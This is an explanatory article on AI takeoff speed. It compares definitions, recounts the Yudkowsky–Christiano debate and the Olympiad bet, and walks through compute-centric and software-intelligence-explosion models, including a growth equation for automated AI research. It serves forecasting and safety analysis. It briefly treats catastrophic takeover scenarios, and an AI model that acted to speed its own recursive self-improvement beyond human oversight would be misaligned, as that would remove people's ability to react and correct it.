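# Fast versus slow AI takeoff, and what a faster-than-expected transition would look like

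## What takeoff speed means and how it is measured

AI takeoff is the period between AI that roughly matches skilled people at most intellectual work and AI that far exceeds them. Takeoff speed is how quickly the world moves from one to the other, and how quickly the effects follow. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, while a gradual one, usually called "slow" in older writing, lasts several years or more. Most fast scenarios rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, which then help more with building the next ones.

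The length matters because it determines how much time people have to react. Over several years, governments can pass laws and researchers can find a dangerous flaw in one system before a much stronger one replaces it, but they can do very little in a few weeks. Interest in the subject rose in autumn 2026, when several forecasters, some long associated with the gradual view, said progress was faster than they had expected because AI had begun to speed up AI research.

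Whether that points to a fast takeoff depends partly on the definition of the term, and people have used quite different ones. Barnett (2020) compiled about a dozen in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, after finding that people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something different from what he had assumed.

### Timelines, speed and jumps

Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, while takeoff speed is how fast AI advances after that. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is only a timelines forecast. It gives dates for the automation of AI research but does not estimate how long superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) would take to follow.

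Takeoff speed is a separate question from when human-level AI will arrive. A person can expect human-level AI in two years followed by a takeoff that lasts ten years, or human-level AI in 2060 followed by a takeoff that lasts a week. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* attempts to make the strongest case for the first combination on safety grounds. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that can do almost any intellectual work.) Arrival date and takeoff speed are not fully independent, though. In the simulations behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), faster takeoffs tend to go with earlier arrival dates, because some of the same assumptions drive both.

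Speed is also different from discontinuity, which is a jump in capability far above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures such a jump by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. A takeoff can be fast without one. Suppose AI ability, on some scale, doubles in twelve months, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The first five doublings take about three years and the next five take less than nine months. There is no jump, and anyone who had plotted the shrinking intervals could have predicted each doubling. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, compared this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerous to ski.

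Whether a path counts as a discontinuity depends on the trend it is compared with. A forecaster who had assumed a steady twelve months per doubling would call the same path discontinuous. AI Impacts leaves the choice of extrapolation to judgement, and Barnett pointed out that a forecaster in 1800 who extrapolated from the previous century would have badly underestimated the next one.

### Four ways to time a takeoff

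The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition of takeoff speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He measured the time from when a machine reaches roughly human level to when it vastly exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. According to Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a reading-group summary of his chapter on the subject, Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but could not exclude a slow one.

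The labels have shifted considerably since then. A six-month takeoff is now called fast and a five-year takeoff gradual, but Bostrom would have called both moderate. His two endpoints are also hard to date in practice. For example, if an AI outperforms every mathematician but cannot manage a small shop, there is no obvious date on which it "reached human level".

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined takeoff speed by economic growth instead of endpoints. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if it does not. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. At 3% a year, output takes more than 23 years to double. The test also applies at lower growth rates, with an eight-year doubling (about 9% a year) coming before a two-year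 doubling (about 41% a year).

Economic history suggests a gradual takeoff. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* searches estimates of past world output for any doubling that was not preceded by one that took four times as long. It finds one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and one probable case around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify. Estimates for prehistoric economies are very rough, and two cases are not many to reason from.

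Barnett noticed that a third outcome is possible, in which output never doubles within a year at all. He called that "no takeoff".

A more serious difficulty is that the verdict can turn on small differences in growth. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes the point by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. The AI part can grow steadily for years while it is too small to show up in the total, and then dominate almost at once. A reply there, evidently Christiano's, has the arithmetic. Suppose AI substitutes perfectly for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output:

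- If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI output equals human output. Four years earlier AI output was only about 1% of human output, so the total has already roughly doubled, and ordinary human growth carries it past the line. The takeoff is slow.
- If AI output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is half of human output. Over the previous four years the total has grown by only about half, or somewhat more with ordinary human growth. The takeoff is fast.

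Both economies grow smoothly, and few people living through them would put them in opposite categories. The same reply puts the chance of a fast takeoff on this test at 40 to 50%, up from 30% in 2018, with almost all of it in worlds close to the boundary. It also says that real economies might fall on the slow side because people and AI systems make each other more productive, which raises output earlier than if their contributions simply added together.

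Other forecasters returned to measuring takeoff by capabilities. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of intellectual tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson guessed at about three years for the capability and about ten for actual use across the economy, if the AI is aligned with human intentions.

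The period Davidson measures ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, with AI that can do every intellectual task as well as a professional. Davidson's three years and a three-year takeoff in Bostrom's sense therefore cover different periods, and anyone comparing the forecasts has to adjust for that. Davidson separately guessed that the later period, from AGI to superintelligence, would take less than a year.

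The newest of the four yardsticks comes from *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026). Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Her yardstick is the number of years of progress those fields would then make in each calendar year, counted at the average human pace of the past 20 years or so.

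Her fast picture begins with a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates through better algorithms, without more or better chips. This produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology hardly changes. Then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months, weeks or days. In her slow picture, the feedback loop also needs machines to take over the physical work, including everything that goes into making chips, so it builds up more gradually and its effects on the physical world appear earlier. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. In the third view, which she attributes to most sceptics of catastrophic AI risk, AI speeds up research modestly or only keeps it from slowing down.

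Cotra's measure is the closest of the four to what most people would want to know. At 100 years of progress per calendar year, a six-month lead in AI would give a country a fifty-year lead in weapons. But nobody publishes a statistic for it, and averaging progress in fields as different as batteries and spacecraft takes considerable judgement. It is also a late signal, because in her own fast scenario it would still be close to one when a company was already running superhuman AI internally.

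### One path under each definition

In a hypothetical scenario, AI can do 20% of intellectual tasks at the start of Year 1 and all of them at the start of Year 5. Eight months later, it can do more than all of humanity working together. Caution and the time needed to build factories and get permits slow its use, so world output grows by about 4% a year through Year 5. Growth then rises to 12%, 20%, 30% and 45% in Years 6 to 9, and output doubles in Year 10. Physical technology advances in Year 5 by as much as it would in one year at the earlier pace, in Year 6 by three years' worth, and in Year 9 by ten.

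| Definition | Reading on this path | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's classes | Eight months from human level to superintelligence | Moderate |
| Present usage | The same eight months | Fast |
| From 20% to 100% of tasks | Four years | Gradual |
| Christiano's test | Output grows about 2.5-fold over Years 6 to 9, before it doubles in Year 10 | Gradual |
| Cotra's yardstick | Ten years of progress per calendar year by Year 9 | Far short of her fast picture |

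With the same AI, slower adoption can make a takeoff count as faster under Christiano's test, which is an awkward property for a definition. If regulators and cautious firms keep growth at 4% until Year 9 and output still doubles in Year 10, the test classifies the takeoff as fast.

### Why a slow takeoff can mean larger effects sooner

Christiano's 2018 essay argued, counterintuitively, that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner. In a fast takeoff, the systems that precede superintelligence matter little, and growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at 30% in between. In a slow takeoff, those earlier systems are already transforming the economy. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 in both cases, AI has changed the world far more by 2038 under the slow takeoff. Alexander pointed out that if the two takeoff curves are overlaid, the "slow" one is higher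 at every point.

A slow takeoff may also finish earlier. Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, reasoned that in a smooth takeoff each generation of AI helps build the next, whereas in a sharp one AI contributes little to AI research until near the end. He wanted to replace "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp" because he worried that policymakers would hear "slow takeoff" and conclude that they had plenty of time.

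Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the fast view, called Christiano's framing disingenuous when the two discussed the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He objected that the two sides do not agree on a fixed date at which superintelligence becomes reachable. On his graph, the slow curve starts to climb only a little before the fast one peaks, and it reaches the top later. He also rejected the growth figures. He mainly expected growth of around 5% a year until an AI kills everyone, with no recorded year of 3,000% growth.

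Yudkowsky is right that Christiano's claim depends on holding the date of superintelligence fixed. Measured from today, a slow takeoff need not bring anything sooner. Christiano's point still holds as a narrower claim about how much warning the world gets before superintelligence, which is what matters for anyone trying to prepare.

### Short timelines with a long delay

Cotra recalls that a decade ago people argued about whether AGI was over a century away or might come in 20 years. Now even people who are relatively sceptical of catastrophic risk often expect AGI within ten years, or five, or say that it is already here. She suspects that many of them also expect AI to take a very long time to transform the physical world, with rich economies still growing at 2% a year after AGI, or perhaps 2.5%. Others who give the same date for AGI expect something like contact with an advanced alien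 species a few years later. Asking the two groups when AGI will arrive would not reveal this disagreement.

Some of the disagreement about takeoff speed comes from differing definitions of AGI. Cotra says that people who expect AGI within a year or two are more likely than others to mean a milder kind of system. Measuring takeoff from a weaker AI makes it look longer, even if the forecasts are otherwise the same.

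### Milestones and measures

More exact milestones help with this. The most widely used come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** the point at which a leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Formally, the AI working alone, on at most 5% of the company's computing power, is as productive as the human coders would be without AI.
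- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. A SAR must match the top human in research taste, which is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The formal test is whether it could, with three months' preparation and a large technology company's resources, fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

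Forecasts start takeoff at different points. The AI Futures Project often counts from the automated coder (AC) milestone to superintelligence, while METR's note counts from the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestone. AC comes first, so counting from it always gives a longer takeoff for the same course of events.

Several measures track progress between the milestones. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the computing power doubles effective compute, as would twice as many chips. A capabilities index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or Anthropic's internal version (AECI), is a single score fitted to results from many benchmarks.

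A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. Forecasts depend heavily on how modelers handle this problem. METR's note reports that a single setting in the AI Futures Project's model, which governs whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

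The last two terms, researcher uplift and overall acceleration, are easy to confuse. Researcher uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. Overall acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than at an earlier baseline rate. In the usual models, overall acceleration is smaller than researcher uplift, because experiments still need computing power and good ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project's earlier model blurred the distinction by assuming, without its forecasters realising it, that a lasting twofold uplift in software research would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency.

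## How the debate moved from 2020 to 2025

Most of the arguments of these years grew out of three older works. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom". Hanson expected inventions to build on one another over decades, as in the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected the whole process to take between a few hours and a few years. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky reframed the question in terms of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking an AI gets back when it puts its thinking into better algorithms or faster computers. He wanted each side to draw its return curve and say which curves were already inconsistent with history. Christiano's 2018 essay restated the gradual view, on the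 premise that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one.

### Two pictures of how technologies arrive

In September 2021, Yudkowsky worked through that essay section by section in a chat channel, then argued with Christiano for about two hours. The transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano) came out in November. Much of it is about how important technologies usually arrive.

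In Christiano's view, somebody builds the first version of a technology a little before it is good enough to matter. Money and people then come in, and it improves fairly smoothly. Sudden large gains happen mostly in neglected areas, where one serious effort can make all the improvements that hobbyists missed. He did not expect AI to be neglected by the time it could drive a takeoff, because investment would be in the trillions of dollars. So an AI that could take off in a month would exist years before any that could do so in a day, and it would take off first.

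Yudkowsky thought big inventions more often come from odd prototypes at the edge of a field. For example, the Wright brothers accounted for almost none of the world's spending on vehicles, and nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of the ideas and a tenth of the transactions. He objected that Christiano's scenario requires a world without secrets, where everybody already knows which path leads to powerful AI and has invested accordingly. In such a world, he wrote, mRNA vaccine factories would have been ready before Covid-19.

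A week later, Christiano and Yudkowsky, joined by Ajeya Cotra, applied their two views to the game of Go. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength. DeepMind's AlphaZero stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is sixteen years of progress in about five. After allowing for better hardware and inflated ratings, he still put it roughly ten years ahead of the trend. He granted that this was a large jump, and explained that hardly anyone had been working on Go before a big laboratory took it up. Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs look for industries that have them.

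Cotra came closest to stating what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about, which was how long an AI system would need to improve itself to superintelligence without human help. Christiano thought that early systems could get there eventually, but too slowly to matter, and that the time needed would then fall steadily, perhaps halving every year. At that rate, an AI that needs two years would arrive about thirteen years before one that needs two hours, so the slower one would start the takeoff. Yudkowsky thought that a system below some threshold would never get there, and that one just above it might already need little time. He would not rule out anything between two hours and two years, while Christiano said "no way" to two hours.

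Christiano was less sure that takeoff itself would be gradual. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Chain reactions and chimpanzees

Christiano argued in his essay that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops do not work like that. In his example, a mediocre nuclear pile does come before a great one, but perhaps only an hour before. Each generation of neutrons in a pile produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons per old one. If a pile starts with a thousand neutrons, a factor of 0.999 leaves none after 10,000 generations, while a factor of 1.001 produces about 22 million.

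The problem with this analogy is that AI improves even below the threshold, because human researchers are working on it. Suppose that AI quality *q* improves at the rate *h* + *rq*, where *h* is the human contribution and *rq* is the AI's. The AI's contribution matches the human one when *rq* equals *h*, and progress is then only twice as fast as it was with human work alone. Christiano made the same point when he asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its ability in ten seconds, rather than earlier, when doubling took a year. He expected AI's ability to double every year until AI took over the work, then to double in six months, and then in three.

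For this model to produce Yudkowsky's result, *r* has to jump because somebody adds a missing piece that suddenly makes AI good at improving AI. Christiano allowed that a hard takeoff would also be very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then one day began. Yudkowsky's main evidence that such pieces exist was human evolution. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human impact. A fairly small number of genetic changes, selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, were enough to make nuclear physics possible. The change was also quick. Astral Codex Ten calculated that the seven million years since the split from chimpanzees, as a share of 500 million years of animal evolution, correspond to about one year in the history of AI.

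Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology. Easy improvements to that skill went unused because they did little for a chimpanzee's survival, and evolution made them quickly once circumstances changed. He argued that AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such improvements early, while the systems are still weak. Yudkowsky answered that it does not matter what evolution selected for. If a small change to a chimpanzee produces a general intelligence, then small changes with that effect are possible, and AI developers may come across one.

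They then argued about what the change had been. Yudkowsky agreed that intelligence would be less frightening if humans were mostly chimpanzees with bigger brains, since increases in brain size would then have brought predictable returns. But he thought that in that case elephants, whose brains are three or four times as heavy as ours, or the large dinosaurs should have reached human intelligence first. He concluded that humans must have had better algorithms. Cotra answered that elephants have fewer synapses and that intelligence may not have been very useful to a dinosaur. She asked whether anyone had calculated how fast brains should have grown, and Yudkowsky had no calculation to hand. Christiano added that chimpanzees are already extraordinarily clever for animals, and that brain growth accelerated in both primates and birds, so whatever happened began long before humans.

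Astral Codex Ten concluded that the analogy to human evolution deserves little weight, which seems right. Human evolution shows that a jump in general ability can happen under a process that was not directed at producing one. But it is a single case with a disputed cause, and it gives no way to estimate how likely a jump is when thousands of engineers are trying to produce one.

### The Olympiad forecasts

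Christiano kept asking for a prediction to bet on. Economic forecasts did not distinguish their views well, because Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep weaker AI from having much effect on output. He said housing, medicine and aircraft are expensive mainly for legal reasons, which a cleverer design does not change. Christiano and Cotra pointed to factories, chips, solar panels and logistics, where nobody needs much permission. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, but he admitted that this might come too late to be helpful.

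Yudkowsky later described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Both stories predict much the same for the next few years. Christiano objected that, if so, Yudkowsky could not keep counting AlphaGo and GPT-3 as evidence for his view. He had a point, since surprising events are weak evidence for a theory that allows almost anything before takeoff.

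Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one difference, over mathematics. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* recorded their forecasts in early 2022. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, between 2022 and 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of a gold medal at 16% or more.

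OpenAI and Google both reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quoted OpenAI as saying that its model worked through two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI had not built the model specifically for mathematics. The prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

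Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so he won one bit of credit. Had no AI won, Christiano would have gained about an eighth of a bit. Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit progress more than slow, smooth scaling does. He said it might also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

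That is a big update from a small bet, and he listed reasons for caution in the same post. Theorem proving had attracted little investment, so a surprise there was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields with heavy investment. Yudkowsky had also thought that an AI would probably not win. Early traders on the prediction market put the chance at 40% to 58%, well above either man's estimate. The medal was better evidence that both men had underestimated how soon AI would be good at mathematics than that either was right about takeoff.

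### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report replaced analogies with a model whose parts people could debate separately. Astral Codex Ten explained how the model works.

Davidson ranks every AI, present and future, by the effective compute needed to train it, and assumes that more effective compute means more ability. GPT-4 took roughly 10^24 operations to train. For an AI that can do all human jobs, Davidson uses a median estimate of about 10^35 from an earlier report by Cotra. An AI that can do 20% of jobs would need an amount between the two, and the length of takeoff depends heavily on that amount.

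He had little evidence. The brains of more and less able people differ by less than a factor of ten, which suggests a small gap. But GPT-3 and GPT-4 differ by a factor of about a hundred, and the step from 20% to 100% of jobs looks bigger than the step between them. He settled on a range of one to nine factors of ten, with most weight around four.

The model then calculates how fast effective compute crosses the gap, which depends on investment and on AI's own contribution to research. Impressive demonstrations lead to a "wakeup", after which investment grows as fast as munitions spending in wartime or the chip industry in its best years. Davidson put the wakeup around 2034, which Alexander already thought was too late when he wrote about the report in 2023. As AI takes over more research tasks, both chips and algorithms improve faster, which produces AI that can take over still more tasks.

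The software side of this loop can be very strong, because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Davidson's example is an AGI that needs 10^32 operations to train over four months and 10^16 operations a second to run. A tenth of the training hardware would then run 100 million copies. He assumed that doubling the efficiency of software would by then take about four million researcher-years, a hundred times today's figure. Dividing that work among the 100 million copies gives a doubling in two weeks, though Davidson put it at about a month.

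Whether 100 million researchers would be that productive depends on bottlenecks, such as waiting for a training run to finish or a chip factory to open. The model represents these with a standard economic formula, in which two inputs *A* and *B* produce output of (*aA*^ρ + *bB*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with the weights *a* and *b* adding up to one. The more negative ρ is, the more a shortage of one input limits output. Davidson set ρ to −0.5. If automation is partial, with both weights at one half, an unlimited supply of *A* from AI raises output only fourfold. If AI takes over so much of the work that the weight of the remaining input falls to a tenth, output can rise a hundredfold.

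Davidson gave each of the sixteen main parameters a range of values and ran the model many times. The typical run produced his three-year estimate, with AI able to do all jobs in 2043 and most of the late acceleration occurring in software. Changing the assumptions easily moved the date, but the acceleration was harder to remove. Very severe bottlenecks or very poor returns from adding more researchers would remove it, and the model's own "conservative" settings also did.

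A three-year median was short enough to worry anyone who found the word "gradual" reassuring. The model also did not address Yudkowsky's objection, because it assumes that ability rises smoothly with effective compute. Somebody might instead find a new kind of AI that makes the compute figures irrelevant, and Davidson acknowledged that his report had mostly assumed this would not happen.

### What revenue could show

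In 2023 Christiano argued that the evidence had begun to favour his gradual view, on which AI earns tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view it earns less before that point, which he took to mean anything from $10 million a year (the scale of ten people in a basement) to $10 trillion. If the fast view's probability is spread evenly over those six factors of ten, a third of it had already been ruled out, because general AI systems were earning about $1 billion a year without a takeoff. That should shift the odds towards the gradual view by a factor of 3/2. If earnings reached $100 billion without a takeoff, the total shift would be a factor of three.

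One critic replied that that prediction doesn't follow from the fast view, just as the half-life of tritium doesn't follow from the conservation of energy. Translation was already an industry of about $60 billion a year, and people had known for decades that machines could do some of it. A believer in fast takeoff could have expected AI to earn a few billion dollars, or even to matter as much as the internet, before levelling off. Christiano then asked where it would level off, and why at $1 trillion rather than $10 trillion. His factor of 3/2 depends on the even spread, which he had chosen on his opponents' behalf. But his question was fair, and an answer given in advance would have made the fast view easier to test.

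Another reply was that people who expected a sudden takeoff had always expected it to start when AI became good enough to do AI research, so smooth progress before then might be mildly surprising but settled little. The same critic offered two-to-one odds that takeoff would count as fast on Christiano's output-doubling test, because AI's capabilities were growing much faster than its value. A defender of the gradual view answered that AI was already doing perhaps a fifth of his work, and that he could not see why the last fraction of a percent would be so special.

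The second reply is stronger. Rising revenue is evidence against the oldest version of the fast view, in which a small, obscure team builds superintelligence before AI has earned much money. But it is very little help in predicting how quickly AI would advance once it could do the research, which is what most of the argument was about by 2023.

### Shorter horizons, longer forecasts

Forecasters got better evidence on that point in 2025, when METR published its first time-horizon results. The 50% time horizon of the best models had been doubling about every 210 days. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At 210 days the horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year, and at 135 days more than sixfold. The faster figure may reflect a one-time jump when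 OpenAI released o3, followed by ordinary progress.

Greenblatt had thought that 2025 might go faster still. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. He had seen a reasonable case for horizons of eight hours by August, but they fell short of that. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, was not a large advance either, although he said he changed his forecast mostly because of the year as a whole. He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

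Greenblatt's forecast had three stages. He expected the length of tasks AI could complete to double about every 170 days, which would bring it to month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. He thought automation might substantially speed up AI research only around then. Reaching that point by the start of 2028 would require doublings every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. He guessed that AI would then take about two more years to be able to do all the engineering in AI research, and between three months and a year and a half after that to do all of the research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, disagreed mostly about the first two stages. He gave about a 35% chance that task lengths would grow at least twice as fast as Greenblatt's trend before reaching one month, while Greenblatt gave 10% or 15%.

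These were mainly changes in timelines. Greenblatt still expected AI to speed up its own development once it was good enough, but he now expected this to start later. Others also moved toward later timelines, for different reasons. The podcaster Dwarkesh (2025) had argued in June that it is hard to get ordinary humanlike work out of language models, largely because they do not keep learning on the job as an employee does. In December the AI Futures Project released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had, mainly because the project now expected AI to help less with the research leading up to that point.

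Anthropic was the notable exception. In March 2025 it had told the White House to expect AI that matched Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. At the end of August its co-founder Jack Clark said things were still "pretty well on track". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* set out what the prediction would require and expressed doubt that it would come true.

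## The case for a fast takeoff driven by automated AI research

Most forecasters who moved to later dates in 2025 still expected AI progress to speed up sharply once AI could do AI research. Their argument starts from the fact that AI companies are openly trying to hand their own research over to their models. It doesn't rely on comparisons with chimpanzees or nuclear piles, or on somebody stumbling on a missing piece. The AI Futures Project, Ajeya Cotra, and Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, have done the most to develop this argument.

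### The loop

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and an AI that can do everything its researchers do. The company runs as many copies as the chips allow and uses them to develop better algorithms, which let it train or run a model with less computing power. After each success, the same chips can run more copies, or smarter ones, which then find the next improvement sooner.

Once AI does the research, better algorithms amount to more researchers, who can then improve the algorithms further. Human research has no such loop, because doubling the efficiency of an AI system doesn't add any people, and a company that wants to go faster has to recruit. Better algorithms also spread quickly, since a company can use one as soon as it has trained a model with it, while a better chip takes years to get from a design to a data centre.

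Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish this software loop from two others. In the chip-technology loop, AI also designs better chips. In the full-stack loop, AI and robots also take over chip production. Both could still reach very high speeds if software progress stalls, though they might start more gradually. A software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while a full-stack explosion would spread it over many countries and industries. The case for a takeoff within months depends almost entirely on the software loop, because factories slow the other two down.

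The main obstacle to the loop is that research gets harder. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. Progress accelerates only if the research staff grows fast enough to make up for this.

### The growth equation

Economists who study growth through research, following Charles Jones, have an equation for this:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

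- ***A*** is the level of software: how much useful AI work the company gets out of its chips, compared with the start.
- ***L*** is the amount of research labour, human or AI.
- **λ** (lambda) is the return to labour. Doubling *L* multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, which lowers λ.
- **β** (beta) is how fast ideas get harder to find. With the same labour, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^β.
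- ***k*** is a constant that covers everything else, including the chips available for experiments.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *L* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so when λ is larger than β, each software improvement makes the next one come faster. Forecasters usually write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β, and many of them call the resulting acceleration a software-only singularity.

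A λ above 1 would be strange for human staff, since doubling the number of people rarely more than doubles progress. It is less strange for AI researchers, because progress that lets a company run twice as many copies usually makes each copy more capable too.

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of *A* takes three months. Each later doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before if *r* is 1.2, and about 1.15 times as long if *r* is 0.8.

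| *r* | Second doubling | First five doublings | First ten doublings | Tenth doubling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.6 months | 12 months | 17 months | 26 days |
| 1.0 | 3 months | 15 months | 30 months | 3 months |
| 0.8 | 3.4 months | 20 months | 60 months | 10 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. A fairly small increase in *r*, from 0.8 to 1.2, cuts the time for ten doublings from five years to less than a year and a half. At 1.2, the equation implies an infinite number of doublings within 23 months, so it must stop holding before then.

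The three cases look similar at first. The second doubling differs by less than a month between the top and bottom rows, and a company could easily attribute that to a good or bad quarter. β also affects how sharply growth accelerates at a given *r*, though not whether it accelerates. With *r* at 1.2 and β at 2 instead of 1, the ten doublings take about 12 months.

The 26-day doubling leaves out the time needed to train new models. Automated researchers may discover better algorithms in 26 days, but many of those algorithms won't help them until the company has trained a new model, which can take months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added these training runs to the AI Futures Project's model, and very fast takeoffs became less likely in its forecasts.

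Companies can shorten training runs, though. A company whose algorithms have become sixteen times as efficient can train for four months and keep the whole gain, or train for one month and keep a fourfold gain. Some improvements also need no new training run, such as a way to run an existing model with less compute. Training time makes a takeoff of a few days hard to believe, but it is a much weaker objection to a takeoff of a year.

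### Where estimates of *r* come from

Nobody can measure *r* directly, because no company has yet handed all of its research to AI. Forecasters estimate it from periods when people did the research. If software efficiency and research labour both grow at steady rates, the equation requires that λ times the growth rate of labour equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. So *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour.

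For example, if efficiency triples every year while research labour doubles, *r* is about 1.6. If the true efficiency gain is only 1.8-fold, *r* is about 0.85. An error of that size in one growth rate is enough to move *r* from above 1 to below it, and both rates are uncertain. To measure efficiency, researchers compare how much computing power models from different years needed to reach the same score. The result depends on the test, and it leaves out abilities that older models lacked regardless of computing power. One forecaster's median estimate is that algorithms recently improved tenfold a year, faster than either labour or computing power grew. That would put *r* well above 1.

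This method also credits labour with some of the progress that came from chips, because companies bought far more chips for experiments while they were hiring. In a software-only explosion the chips stay fixed, so the relevant *r* is lower than the historical one. How much lower depends on how well extra labour can make up for missing experiments. Training runs also grew enormously over the same years. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raised the possibility that many algorithmic advances depend on this growth, because some algorithms only become useful at a larger scale. If so, a company with fixed chips would run short of such advances.

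In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with a central value of 1.2. They started with efficiency trends and adjusted them, partly because better algorithms also produce more capable models with the same computing power. With β at 1 and a first doubling of three months, ten doublings would take about thirty years if *r* is 0.4 and less than four months if it is 3.6.

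The model behind *AI 2027* rested on even less evidence. Its forecasters guessed how long human researchers, working without AI, would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), then calculated the *r* that this implied. The AI Futures Project later called this method crude. In that model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, a much stronger feedback than *r* = 1.2 would give.

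### How many years of progress could fit into one

Davidson and Houlden asked how large a software explosion would be, as well as whether one would happen. Their model has three main unknowns: how much faster research goes when AI first takes it over, the value of *r*, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They repeatedly sampled values for all three and expressed the results as years of AI progress at the recent combined rate for software and chips.

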